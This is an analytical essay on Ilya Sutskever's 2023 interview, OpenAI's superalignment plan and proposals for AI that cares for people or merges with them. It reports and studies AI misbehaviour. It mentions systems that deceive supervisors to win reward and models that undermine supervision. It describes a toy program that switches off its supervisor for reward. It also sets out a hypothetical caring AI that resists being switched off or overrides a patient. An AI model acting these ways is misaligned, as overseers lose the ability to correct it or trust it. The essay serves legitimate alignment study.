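# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 MIT Technology Review interview on superalignment and people merging with AI

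## The October 2023 interview, the superalignment project and the first reactions

On 26 October 2023, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. When the journalist Will Douglas Heaven asked what he planned to do next, Sutskever said he now wanted to work out how to keep a future AI, far more capable than any person, from turning against the people who built it. He also said he hoped such an AI would see people the way parents see their children, and that many people might one day choose to become part AI. Sutskever rarely gave interviews. Three weeks later, he and other members of OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reporters went back to the interview for clues about what Sutskever believed.

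Sutskever first became known for AlexNet, a neural network he built in 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton, his teacher at the University of Toronto, and Alex Krizhevsky, another student. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier software. Google bought Hinton's small company and hired Sutskever. At Google, he helped show that similar networks could handle words and sentences. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Mollman's profile for Fortune, recounts that he left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI at Elon Musk's urging.

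### What Sutskever told Heaven

Heaven began by reporting that Sutskever's priority had shifted from the next GPT model or image generator to stopping a superintelligence from going rogue. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. An AI goes rogue when it acts against human intent in ways that people cannot correct.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do the intellectual tasks a person can do. Sutskever called it "a useful threshold, a point of reference", in the English wording that Adgully's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever unlocks AI's future* reproduced, and didn't treat the term as precise. He expected AGI because of an analogy with the brain, which Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a translation of the interview, gives at some length. Brains and artificial networks both take in data, combine the signals and pass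 them on or not according to some simple rule. So, he reasoned, if a brain can do something, a very large artificial network should be able to do something similar. The analogy doesn't show how large the network must be or how to train it. Heaven pointed out that many researchers thought AGI would need another conceptual breakthrough, while some thought it would never come.

Sutskever also cited the record of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. "One doesn't bet against deep learning," he said in a passage that AIPressRoom's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reprinted, because researchers had found a way around each obstacle within six months or a year. ChatGPT's reception surprised even him, since he had found it unreliable on facts before its release and expected the public to find it dull. Instead it "allowed machine learning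 researchers to dream", a line that Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Cofounder* cited as the reason AGI was no longer a fringe topic.

Heaven then asked about a February 2022 Twitter post in which Sutskever had written that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious". Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Be “Slightly Conscious”?* (2022) was among the scornful responses. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, replied that a large field of wheat might in the same way be slightly pasta. Sutskever laughed at Heaven's question, but he hadn't been joking in the post. He compared a language model to a Boltzmann brain, a thought experiment in physics in which random fluctuations form a working brain that promptly vanishes. In the same way, whatever is there while the network runs is gone when the conversation ends. He said that something might really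 be there during that time; he wasn't sure, but he found the possibility hard to argue against. The comparison illustrates how brief such an experience would be, but it gives no reason to think that the experience occurs, and Sutskever offered no test for it.

Sutskever illustrated superintelligence with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. No expert expected its 37th move in the second game. Commentators took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight across every subject. He said such machines would "see things that we don't see" (Business Today, *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise*, 2023).

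Move 37 is a good illustration of the problem Sutskever had started working on, though he perhaps didn't make full use of it. The experts watching misjudged the move, but they could see their mistake from the rest of the game because Go has a score. If an AI proposed an equally strange economic policy or design for a new AI system, people would have to judge it without a score.

Sutskever then discussed his new project and the safeguard he hoped for, an AI that cares for people as parents care for children. He had made the same comparison in Time's 2023 profile *Ilya Sutskever*, where he called instilling such care "imprinting". Heaven thought they had finished, but Sutskever then asked whether people would still have a place among machines smarter than they are, even if they solved the problem of rogue AI. He said one possibility was that "many people will choose to become part AI", starting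 with the most daring. When Heaven asked whether he would do it himself, Sutskever said maybe and left the room.

### The argument behind superalignment

Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, had announced the project on 5 July 2023 in the company's *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Superalignment was OpenAI's name for that work applied to superintelligence, and for the team that would do it.

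They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive this decade. They supported this modest claim only by pointing out how uncertain the pace of development was. They deliberately focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was the harder target. OpenAI also had some private grounds for expecting fast progress. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project on training models to reason convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He describes spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take it in.

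In 2023, companies aligned their chatbots mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they approve of. The method therefore works only as well as people can judge the answers.

Sutskever and Leike argued that people won't be able to judge reliably what a much smarter system does. One worry is that there would be too much work to check. When Leike explained the project to the podcast host Daniel Filan, he spoke of the equivalent of millions of virtual people producing far more research than anyone could read (Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). The other worry is manipulation. *AISN 14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, gave the example of a system that deceives its supervisors into rewarding it, in which case the feedback would train the wrong behaviour.

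So they concluded that current methods "will not scale to superintelligence". This follows if people have to judge without help, but the team meant to try two ways around the problem. People might judge better with help from AI, or a model that has learned good behaviour on tasks people can check might carry it over to tasks they can't. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the second approach might fail too. Its leaders still want precautions before such systems arrive. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for AI companies to share a cap on the intelligence of their systems and raise it only once the right protections were in place.

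### The plan

Sutskever and Leike wanted their team to build an automated alignment researcher rather than align a superintelligence directly. This would be an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, run on vast amounts of computing power. It would work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same for the next system, and so on.

Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over one type of task after another, rather than replacing whole employees. Some of these tasks are ordinary engineering, such as writing and running experiments. Others are particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the work automated. The difference matters because the remaining human work limits total output to 100 times what people could produce alone in the first case, and 1,000 times in the second.

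The first step is training, in which the team would use AI systems to help grade other AI systems on work that people find hard to grade, an approach known as scalable oversight. Leike's simplest example was a program with a bug. People often miss bugs, but if a second model writes a critique that points to the faulty line, a person can usually see that the critique is right. He thought the same held for research, because recognising a good paper is easier than writing one. A person with a trained assistant can therefore supervise a harder task, the system trained on that task can become the next assistant, and the process repeats. This approach depends on work remaining easier to check than to do as the tasks get harder. Nobody had shown this for alignment research, where experts disagree about what good work looks like.

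The team would then validate the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Leike wanted to keep at least some of these checks out of training so that the model never learned to pass them. Finally, the team would stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". The newsletter called this the largest such commitment by any leading lab or government. Because the pledge covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would be a shrinking share of the company's supply as OpenAI grew. The South China Morning Post made this less clear by reporting the pledge as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has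 secured over the next four years".

### Who checks the automated researcher?

An AI that can do alignment research at a human level is a powerful system, and someone has to align it before it can help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made this point forcefully in July 2023 in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He praised the announcement's account of the problem but was deeply sceptical of the solution. He argued that such a system would in effect be an AGI, and just as able to work on making AI more powerful. He also expected errors to accumulate, as in a game of telephone, if one system aligned a second and the second aligned a third, because each would inherit the flaws of the last.

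Filan raised a similar worry with Leike, that a machine creative enough to do this research and expert in how AI goes wrong already sounds dangerous. Leike said this was an empirical question. His team could measure how good a model was at frightening things, such as lying coherently or copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. He also thought the machine wouldn't need long-term goals of its own, because people could give it small, separate tasks and combine the results. Filan doubted that this was compatible with automating 99.9% of the work, since deciding what to do next requires a view of the whole project. Leike suggested putting the wider aims into the instructions and having people judge whether each proposed direction looked good, without waiting years to see how it turned out. This might produce a less capable system than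 some other training method would, but a research assistant used inside OpenAI doesn't have to beat a competitor's product.

Leike responded to the point that the same machine could speed up AI development in general. He said that if both kinds of research benefit equally, alignment gains more because fewer people work on it. This is true if each side gets the same number of extra virtual researchers, but if each side's output doubles, the balance between them does not change.

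Leike's most specific proposal was a way to measure whether a model is withholding information. Testers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, so they know which version is worse. They train one copy of the model to tell the good version from the flawed one, and have another copy write a critique. If the first copy identifies the flawed version 90% of the time, but the critiques mention the flaw only 60% of the time, the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap, and a small gap would be somewhat reassuring. He thought training could extract the missing information from few examples. If a single neuron held the answer (he stressed that real networks don't work like this), the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For a billion neurons, about 30 examples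 would be enough if each one halved the candidates.

Filan objected that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people and a detector of things that merely look like flaws, and that the two could still agree perfectly. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see how much effort it took to get it past the checks.

That experiment would be worth running, but it would address only part of the objection. A team that builds ten deceptive models and catches all ten has learned something about those ten kinds of deception. The greater danger is a model that misbehaves in a way nobody thought to build, or one more capable than any of the test models, which is what thezvi meant by calling this the wrong threat to test for. He also pointed out that an automated search removes only the problems it can find. Keeping the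 validation checks out of training helps with this, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a team that retrains a model until it passes is still selecting for models that pass. OpenAI itself said that its assumptions could break, and that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision. Validation and stress tests could have given OpenAI good reasons to reject a bad automated researcher, but much weaker reasons to trust one that passed.

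Others who took the danger seriously disagreed over what OpenAI should do instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, had described an earlier version of the approach as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". In a post written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger, they disagreed with the plan but welcomed OpenAI's stating one, and they challenged its rivals to do the same. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira called on the company to pause in his opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

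### How people received it

Heaven was sceptical in the article. He called much of what Sutskever said "wild", though less wild than it would have sounded a year or two earlier, and wrote that Sutskever saw superintelligence coming "with the foresight of a true believer". Sutskever had told him that AGI could make health care a thousand times cheaper and a thousand times better, cure diseases and solve global warming. Heaven replied that with a technology that doesn't exist, "you can say whatever you want about it". MIT Technology Review's newsletter *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* (2023) used these lines to present the interview.

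Heaven also reported that some well-known critics of the industry had mocked the July announcement, rather than the interview itself. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, remarked on how many grand and empty words the blog post contained. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, shuddered at the thought of a ChatGPT even more closely aligned with OpenAI's own technologists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, joked that her alignment was bigger than theirs. None of these one-line posts addressed the argument about supervision, but Gebru's did point to something OpenAI had left vague. The company defined the goal as making AI follow "human intent" without saying which humans it meant.

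The first press coverage of the interview focused on its strangest parts. On 31 October, Business Today led with people merging with AI and told readers that Sutskever might be among the first to do it, giving his "maybe" more weight than he did. Wallstreetcn put his remark about consciousness in its headline. The coverage gave the case for superalignment a few sentences, although Sutskever had spent more of his working life on superalignment than on either of the other subjects.

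On 17 November OpenAI's board fired Altman, and people began to read the interview as evidence about a power struggle. Mollman returned to it the next day and quoted a plainer line: "It's obviously important that any superintelligence anyone builds does not go rogue." He set it beside a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed over safety and how fast to sell AI products. The interview shows that Sutskever was worried about superintelligence but contains nothing about a dispute with Altman.

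Heaven returned to the interview two years later in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), which also circulates as *Are you feeling it?*. He argued that belief in AGI has much in common with a conspiracy theory because the definition keeps shifting, the deadlines pass without consequence, and nobody can prove the believers wrong. His example of mixed-up motives was Sutskever, who had spent his career laying the foundations for a technology that now terrified him. Heaven quoted the answer Sutskever gave when he asked him why he had turned to reining it in: "I'm doing it for my own self-interest."

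The essay is better on how people talk about AGI than on whether they are right. Heaven took some of his evidence from the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and the rapid progress of models since then has weakened that evidence. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told him that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI won't happen. Sutskever's worry about what would go wrong if people built machines whose work they could no longer judge doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories mostly doesn't address it.

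## Building AI that cares for people as parents care for children

OpenAI's announcement defined the goal of superalignment as AI that follows human intent, but Sutskever had already hoped to grow an AI that "loves humanity". *Heard It Through the AI*, a 2022 profile in U of T Magazine, mentions this hope alongside the everyday work of making sure each OpenAI product did "what it's asked to do". In 2023 he told TIME that parents look after a baby even though they are far more capable than it is, which he saw as a reason to think such an AI could exist. "It can be done," he said. "How does this imprinting work?" He thought the imprinting would have to be very strong by the time AI systems became too clever for people to understand.

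"Imprinting" is a slightly odd word here, because biologists use it for the way a newly hatched duckling attaches to its mother, whereas Sutskever wanted the stronger party to become attached to the weaker one.

Sutskever's example of parents and babies shows that a capable being can care about a much less capable one, but not that the weaker one can bring this about. Evolution, not the babies, produced parental care, over a very long time in which the children of neglectful parents tended to die. People building a superintelligence would have to produce that care themselves while being the weaker party, and they couldn't risk many failed attempts. For the example to support a plan, training must also be able to produce this kind of care, the care must extend to everyone, and people must want to keep receiving it.

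### Obedience, care and correction

An AI that follows people's intentions, one that cares about their welfare and one that lets people correct it might behave identically for years, until someone insists on a harmful choice. Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes tells the AI that manages his prescriptions to cancel his insulin, because he has read that fasting will cure him. An obedient AI might warn him, but then it cancels the order. A caring AI refuses, or perhaps rings his doctor. A correctable AI could cancel the order or refuse, but if the people responsible for it decide that it acted wrongly, it lets them stop it and change what it does next time.

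An AI that obeyed the man's deeper intent might refuse to cancel his insulin, just as a caring AI would, because he wants to get well and cancelling it would defeat that wish. Care is less likely to make an AI accept correction. An AI that is sure the man will die without insulin has a reason to stop anyone from switching the AI off, and the more it cares, the stronger that reason is. It will resist just as hard if it is relying on an outdated diagnosis. Sutskever discussed care with TIME but did not mention correction.

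### Can training reproduce what parents feel?

Parental care came from evolution and works through the body, and a language model has neither that history nor that kind of body. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying.

Sutskever doesn't know how evolution did it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is easy to see how genes could make people want food that smells good, because they only have to connect a smell sensor to the brain's reward system. But no sensor detects whether a person is in good standing with others. A large part of the brain has to work that out, and the genes somehow make people care about the result, which he called "really mysterious".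 His best guess was that the genes point to a fixed place in the brain and reward whatever happens there, but he rejected it because children who have lost half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

Patel read the same facts more hopefully. The brainstem is crude and doesn't represent what success means in a modern society, yet it seems to steer the much more intelligent cortex toward success anyway. Sutskever added that social desires probably evolved quickly and that they appear even in people with serious mental conditions, so perhaps the mechanism is simple enough for people to find. This is a fair answer to the claim that only biology can produce care, but it gives engineers very little to build. The steering also goes wrong when conditions change. Sutskever gave the example of hunger, which misleads people now that food is plentiful. A superintelligence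 would presumably change its surroundings far more than farming changed ours.

Parents also favour their own children. Many would spend on a son's education what could save several strangers, and few people blame them. An AI with a parent's feelings would need to know whether its children were its owner, its maker's customers or everyone alive. This is another form of Gebru's question about whose intent counts. The best reply is that developers needn't copy the favouritism along with the care. Adoptive parents show that a parent's love doesn't depend on shared genes, but they still favour the children they adopt, so the impartiality would have to come from somewhere else.

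Parents overrule a three-year-old who runs towards a road, and this seems acceptable partly because the child will one day make her own decisions. People in the care of a superintelligence would never catch up with it. A defender of Sutskever could say that caring for adults includes respecting their choices, and offer as a model a grown daughter who looks after her elderly father and mostly lets him decide. That model is more attractive, but it loses much of what made the baby such a good example, because most parents care for a baby almost automatically, while grown children care for their parents much less reliably.

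### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton made nearly the same proposal in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025) reported it for Fortune in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, and Egan for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton thought it hopeless to keep AI submissive, because a smarter system would find ways around any restriction. He expected any intelligent agent to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. So he wanted developers to build in "maternal instincts", though he didn't know how. He said a mother and her baby were the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He told Zhao that December that he had held this view for only a few months. Sutskever, his former student, had described the idea to TIME two years earlier.

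"Controlling" overstates a baby's power over its mother. A baby can get itself fed at three in the morning, but it can't decide where the family lives or choose another mother. Hinton later presented this as an advantage. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant and "you can't fire your mother". People would give up a lot by losing the power to dismiss an AI, since it is a large part of being able to correct it. Hinton was willing to give it up because he thought people would lose it anyway: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He is right to prefer the parent if those are the only two outcomes, and the case for his proposal depends heavily on there being no third.

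He also expected most AI mothers to keep their instincts, since they wouldn't want people to die. This is reasonable, because an agent that cares about people has a reason to go on caring about them. But an agent whose care was slightly flawed would have the same kind of reason to keep the flaw.

Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision who runs the startup World Labs, told Egan that Hinton had framed the issue wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. That is a good objection to choosing a machine parent, but it doesn't answer Hinton's claim that people may soon have no better choice. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment startup Softmax, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in AI. He would still have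 to explain why a superintelligence would keep collaborating with people who had little to offer it.

### Experiments on care

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026) quotes that exchange in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and describes a first attempt in a very small simulated world. A few people become thirsty and ask for water, and a learning program has two steps to serve each request. The program also earns a separate reward for its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the program has to replace it before serving it. Balogh reversed the roles in Hinton's proposal, making the program the child. A supervising network, the mother, teaches it to look after other people and then leaves.

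A program rewarded only for its own task learned nothing about care. When Balogh reversed every label that marked an outcome as harmful or harmless, the program's training came out exactly the same. Penalties for harm helped only up to a point. With 3 points of thanks for serving someone and a penalty of 1,000 for neglect, the program still scored higher by neglecting people whenever its own task was worth more than 1,003 points.

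Balogh therefore moved care out of the reward. The program learned to score each action by its expected consequences for the person affected, and its own reward could not change the score. A veto then ruled out low-scoring actions whenever an acceptable one was available. In a further test, Balogh let the networks keep learning in ways that deliberately blurred the difference between harmful and harmless responses, but accepted each change only if the network could still recover its earlier judgements. These networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

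Two of the smaller results bear directly on the comparison with parents. A program that had learned the names of the two people it grew up with failed a newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases, while one that processed everybody in the same way served newcomers at once, so impartiality was possible but came from the design. Balogh also gave the program a way to switch off its supervisor. When the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task, switching her off earned it more reward. The program did so while still keeping to the rules about harm, which made it caring in Balogh's sense but not correctable.

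All this is far from a superintelligence. Balogh wrote the definition of harm in advance, and the guarantees rely on sorting every situation and action into one of 27 types. Nobody has such a list for ordinary life. The experiment also didn't measure whether the child was more capable than the mother, which is the most important part of Hinton's proposal. It does show how care could survive temptation once someone has managed to specify it.

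Other researchers have trained full-sized language models to sound caring. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation, and trained five models on them. They tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals', and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. The team also trained three models on a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth probably caused the extra errors.

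Warmth in this study means wording that leads users to infer good intentions, and a model can produce that without any concern for their welfare. Such a model would fail users like the man who wants to stop his insulin, who may well be feeling low. But the damage may not be inevitable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had seen no such change on a standard test. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the replies stayed warm while calming them down, and this reduced the problem across four models. Perhaps the earlier models had learned to give way because warm replies in their training data usually went along with the user, whereas good parents can be warm and still say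 no.

### From people to sentient life

By the time he spoke to Patel, Sutskever was running his own company and now wanted AI to care about more than people. He thought companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning any being that can feel. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares about people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He also suggested that people feel empathy, even for animals, because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, as this is the most efficient way. An AI might come to care about others for the same reason.

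He gave no argument that the AI would be sentient, and in the 2022 profile he had called sentient AI "an unlikely scenario". But the point about circuits may not depend on sentience, since a system that feels nothing could reuse its model of itself just as efficiently.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing that point. The team gave three language models a story in which a burglar called Bob asks which room holds an expensive object. In the story, the model wants the object for itself, so sending Bob to the other room counts as deception. The team then trained each model to process sentences about recommending a room to Bob the same way as matching sentences about recommending one to itself. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to about 9% and 3% in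 the two larger ones. Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. After the training, the models could still tell Bob's point of view from their own with at least 95% accuracy.

These large effects have a fairly simple explanation. A model recommending a room to itself would pick the one with the expensive object, so a model that treats Bob's question as its own will name that room. This makes it honest with Bob without making it care what happens to him. The smallest model also kept deceiving almost every time when the researchers changed the story to a treasure hunt. Understanding someone through a shared circuit is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them.

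The way people treat animals, which Sutskever's argument draws on, is also a worrying precedent. People feel empathy for animals but still farm them by the billion, and Sutskever conceded that this empathy might not be "big enough". If a superintelligence felt about people as people feel about animals, people would depend on empathy that might also be too weak.

Patel had a different objection. If AIs are sentient, most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them, and people will be a tiny minority. An AI that cared about all of them equally might give human interests very little weight. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one, but he thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to draw on when the time came. In his defence, an AI could care about every sentient being without adding up their interests and siding with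 the majority, just as a decent government protects small minorities. But when AIs and people compete for land or electricity, the goal of caring about sentient life doesn't determine how much each side should get. Telling the AI to put people first would help, but it would remove the feature that was supposed to make the broader goal easier to achieve.

Sutskever then suggested capping the power of the strongest superintelligence, which he said would address many of these concerns, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He worried that a powerful enough system might pursue even a sensible goal, such as care for sentient life, so single-mindedly that "we might not like the results". People are less dangerous because they tire of one reward and move on to another, and he wondered whether the answer was to avoid building the usual kind of reward-seeking agent. A cap would limit the damage from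 one system's mistaken idea of care, but it wouldn't answer Patel, because a very large number of capped AIs would still outnumber people. The companies or governments that agreed on a cap would also have to enforce it on one another.

Sutskever expected several such systems to appear at about the same time. If the first few cared about people and other sentient life, he thought things could go well "for quite some time". His long-term fallback was for people to become part AI, a solution he said he didn't like.

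## People choosing to become part AI

Sutskever was cautious when he spoke to Heaven about people becoming part AI. He gave no date and didn't claim that anyone would follow the most daring. Business Today quotes him as saying, "Maybe others will follow. Or not." Wallstreetcn's translation adds that people would do it to try to keep up. Asked about himself, he said he didn't know whether he would be the first, though he had thought about it, and then said "maybe."

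Sutskever had been talking about the idea since at least March 2023, when Patel asked him whether he would be satisfied living in an "AI retirement home" once AGI arrived. Sutskever replied that the world would change so much that people would find it hard to understand events or contribute to them. Some, he said, would therefore choose to become part AI to expand their minds and help solve society's hardest problems. When Patel asked if he would do it, he said, "It is very tempting." In November 2025 he told Patel that he didn't like this solution. The two answers are compatible, since someone can be tempted by an implant and still dislike a future in which everyone needs one.

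### Three challenges

Sutskever gave a fuller reason in a July 2023 video interview with the technology investor Sven Strohband. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* transcribes the part about safety, where he listed three challenges.

He began with alignment, which he compared to making a nuclear reactor that won't melt down even if there is an earthquake or somebody smashes a truck into it. He next worried that the people controlling superintelligences would have interests of their own. He hoped the superintelligence would help with this, because it would understand reality better than its owners. That seems optimistic if the AI is merely obedient, since a dictator's AI would then help the dictator.

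For the last challenge, Sutskever assumed that people had solved the other two and were living long, healthy lives in great abundance. He said things would still change, because natural selection applies to ideas and organisations as well as to living things. One way to deal with this, he said, would be "maybe the Neuralink solution". Neuralink is Elon Musk's company for brain–computer interfaces, devices that read or write brain signals and link them to a computer.

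Sutskever didn't explain how selection would do the damage, but one can imagine how it could. Suppose two shipping companies own equally obedient AIs. One has its managers approve each contract, while the other lets its AI sign within a second. If the AI's decisions are better as well as faster, the second company takes the customers, and the first either drops its managers or closes. This could happen without any AI disobeying or any owner wishing the managers harm. If ministries and countries compete in the same way, institutions that wait for human approval will gradually lose to those that don't.

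### From owning an AI to sharing its understanding

In November 2025 Sutskever described the same problem from one person's point of view. He told Patel that a universal high income might keep everybody comfortable for a while, but that political arrangements don't last. So perhaps each person could have an AI that earns their money, argues for their needs in politics and sends them a report, to which they reply, "Great, keep it up." He thought this was precarious because the person would no longer be taking part.

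He seems right about that. The owner of a country estate can leave everything to an honest steward for thirty years and live very well. But if the steward dies or the law changes, she may find out late and won't know enough to take over. The steward's obedience doesn't protect her, because she no longer knows which orders to give.

Sutskever's answer was "some kind of Neuralink++", a brain implant far more advanced than today's. Everything the AI understood would be "transmitted wholesale" to the person, who would also be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He thought this would make the arrangement last.

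This argument is better than the short remark to Heaven, but Sutskever moves rather quickly from understanding to taking part. An airline passenger who knew everything the pilot knew would still have no control over the plane. To take part, a person must also be able to change what the AI does, soon enough to matter. Sutskever described the AI's understanding passing to the person, but didn't explain how the person's decisions would reach the AI.

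### Altman's and Musk's reasons

Altman had argued in *The Merge* (2017) that people and machines were already merging gradually, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He thought a full merge was probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He preferred "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Altman saw merging as a way to prevent conflict with AI, whereas Sutskever describes people doing it after they have avoided that conflict.

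Altman also defined merging very loosely. It might mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a merge. The distinction matters because two friends can still want the same thing when only one can have it, and Altman hoped merging would avoid that conflict.

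In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that people pushed other primates into small habitats and zoos after becoming much smarter than them, and that people could end up the same way. Neuralink's long-term aim is "symbiosis" with AI, which he explained in a 2024 interview mostly in terms of communication speed (Fridman, in *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said an AI might exchange terabits (trillions of bits) every second, so a person talking to it would seem about as responsive as a tree, and even a kindly AI would get bored.

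He estimated that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words). This estimate counts each token as one bit. If a word carries about ten bits, someone who speaks 16,000 words a day averages nearly two bits per second. The difference is negligible compared with a terabit per second.

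### Whether merging would help

Merging with an unaligned AI would make a person no safer, and probably less safe, because a device that writes to the brain would give a manipulative AI a more direct way to influence its supervisors. This objection barely applies to Sutskever, who brought up merging only after supposing that people had solved alignment. It is a much bigger problem for Altman, whose idea of a single team requires members who already care about one another, and for Musk insofar as he relies on implants to protect people from AI.

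Sutskever's idea is harder to defend if a human brain would add nothing. Suppose a third shipping company gives its managers implants. If they still need a minute to weigh each contract, the company loses to the one without managers. If the AI does the weighing and the managers merely experience its conclusions as their own, the company could save money by leaving them out. Merging therefore survives natural selection only if the human part contributes something the AI can't do as well alone.

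A faster connection doesn't settle this, because the brain using it is still slow. Musk told Fridman that he listens to podcasts at one and a half times or twice normal speed, and Fridman could only imagine what ten times would be like. Musk also granted that putting an idea into a few words may help people find what is essential in it, and he expected faster communication to be wordier.

Musk's best reply is that people might supply the purpose and leave the thinking to the AI. He described the brain's limbic system as a simple source of wants, such as food and sex, which the much cleverer cortex works to satisfy. Phones and computers already serve as a third layer, and a benign AI might likewise work to keep the human limbic system happy. Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, and Musk agreed that some do. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one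 body that lives or dies as a whole. An AI connected to a brain doesn't depend on that brain in the same way, so someone would still have to solve the alignment problem to make it willing to serve.

Others think people will need to change. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without a much closer fusion with machines. That is a good reason to hope merging works, but it doesn't show that merged people could compete with AI operating on its own. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, proposes superhuman minds that closely resemble the human brain, including brains with implants, as a solution to AI safety. Such a mind might at least begin with human motives, but in his second challenge Sutskever worried about human motives combined with enormous power.

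Governments could also require companies to keep people involved, however slow those people are. This may be the most practical protection, and it doesn't need implants. Sutskever would presumably answer that such laws don't last either.

### Would it still be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, that someone who merges with AI might not be the same person afterwards. Some philosophers think a person continues to exist as long as her memories and overall mental make-up do. Others think she is her physical brain and body, and still others think there is no self to preserve. Many advocates of merging hold a version of the first view called patternism, which says a person is the pattern of computation her brain carries out, so she survives wherever that pattern does, even in a computer.

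Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, signs up to have his mind transferred to an android. The android wakes up believing it is Jake, but Jake himself climbs out of the scanner as ill as before. Both have the same pattern and they can't both be Jake, so having the pattern isn't enough to be him. A patternist could add that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. This correctly identifies the man in the scanner as Jake, but it also means nobody can survive by uploading.

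The example is a much stronger objection to uploading than to Sutskever's implant, which would leave the original brain in place and create no second Jake. Schneider also warns that if AI can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would end a person's conscious life. An implant that only adds to the brain would avoid this.

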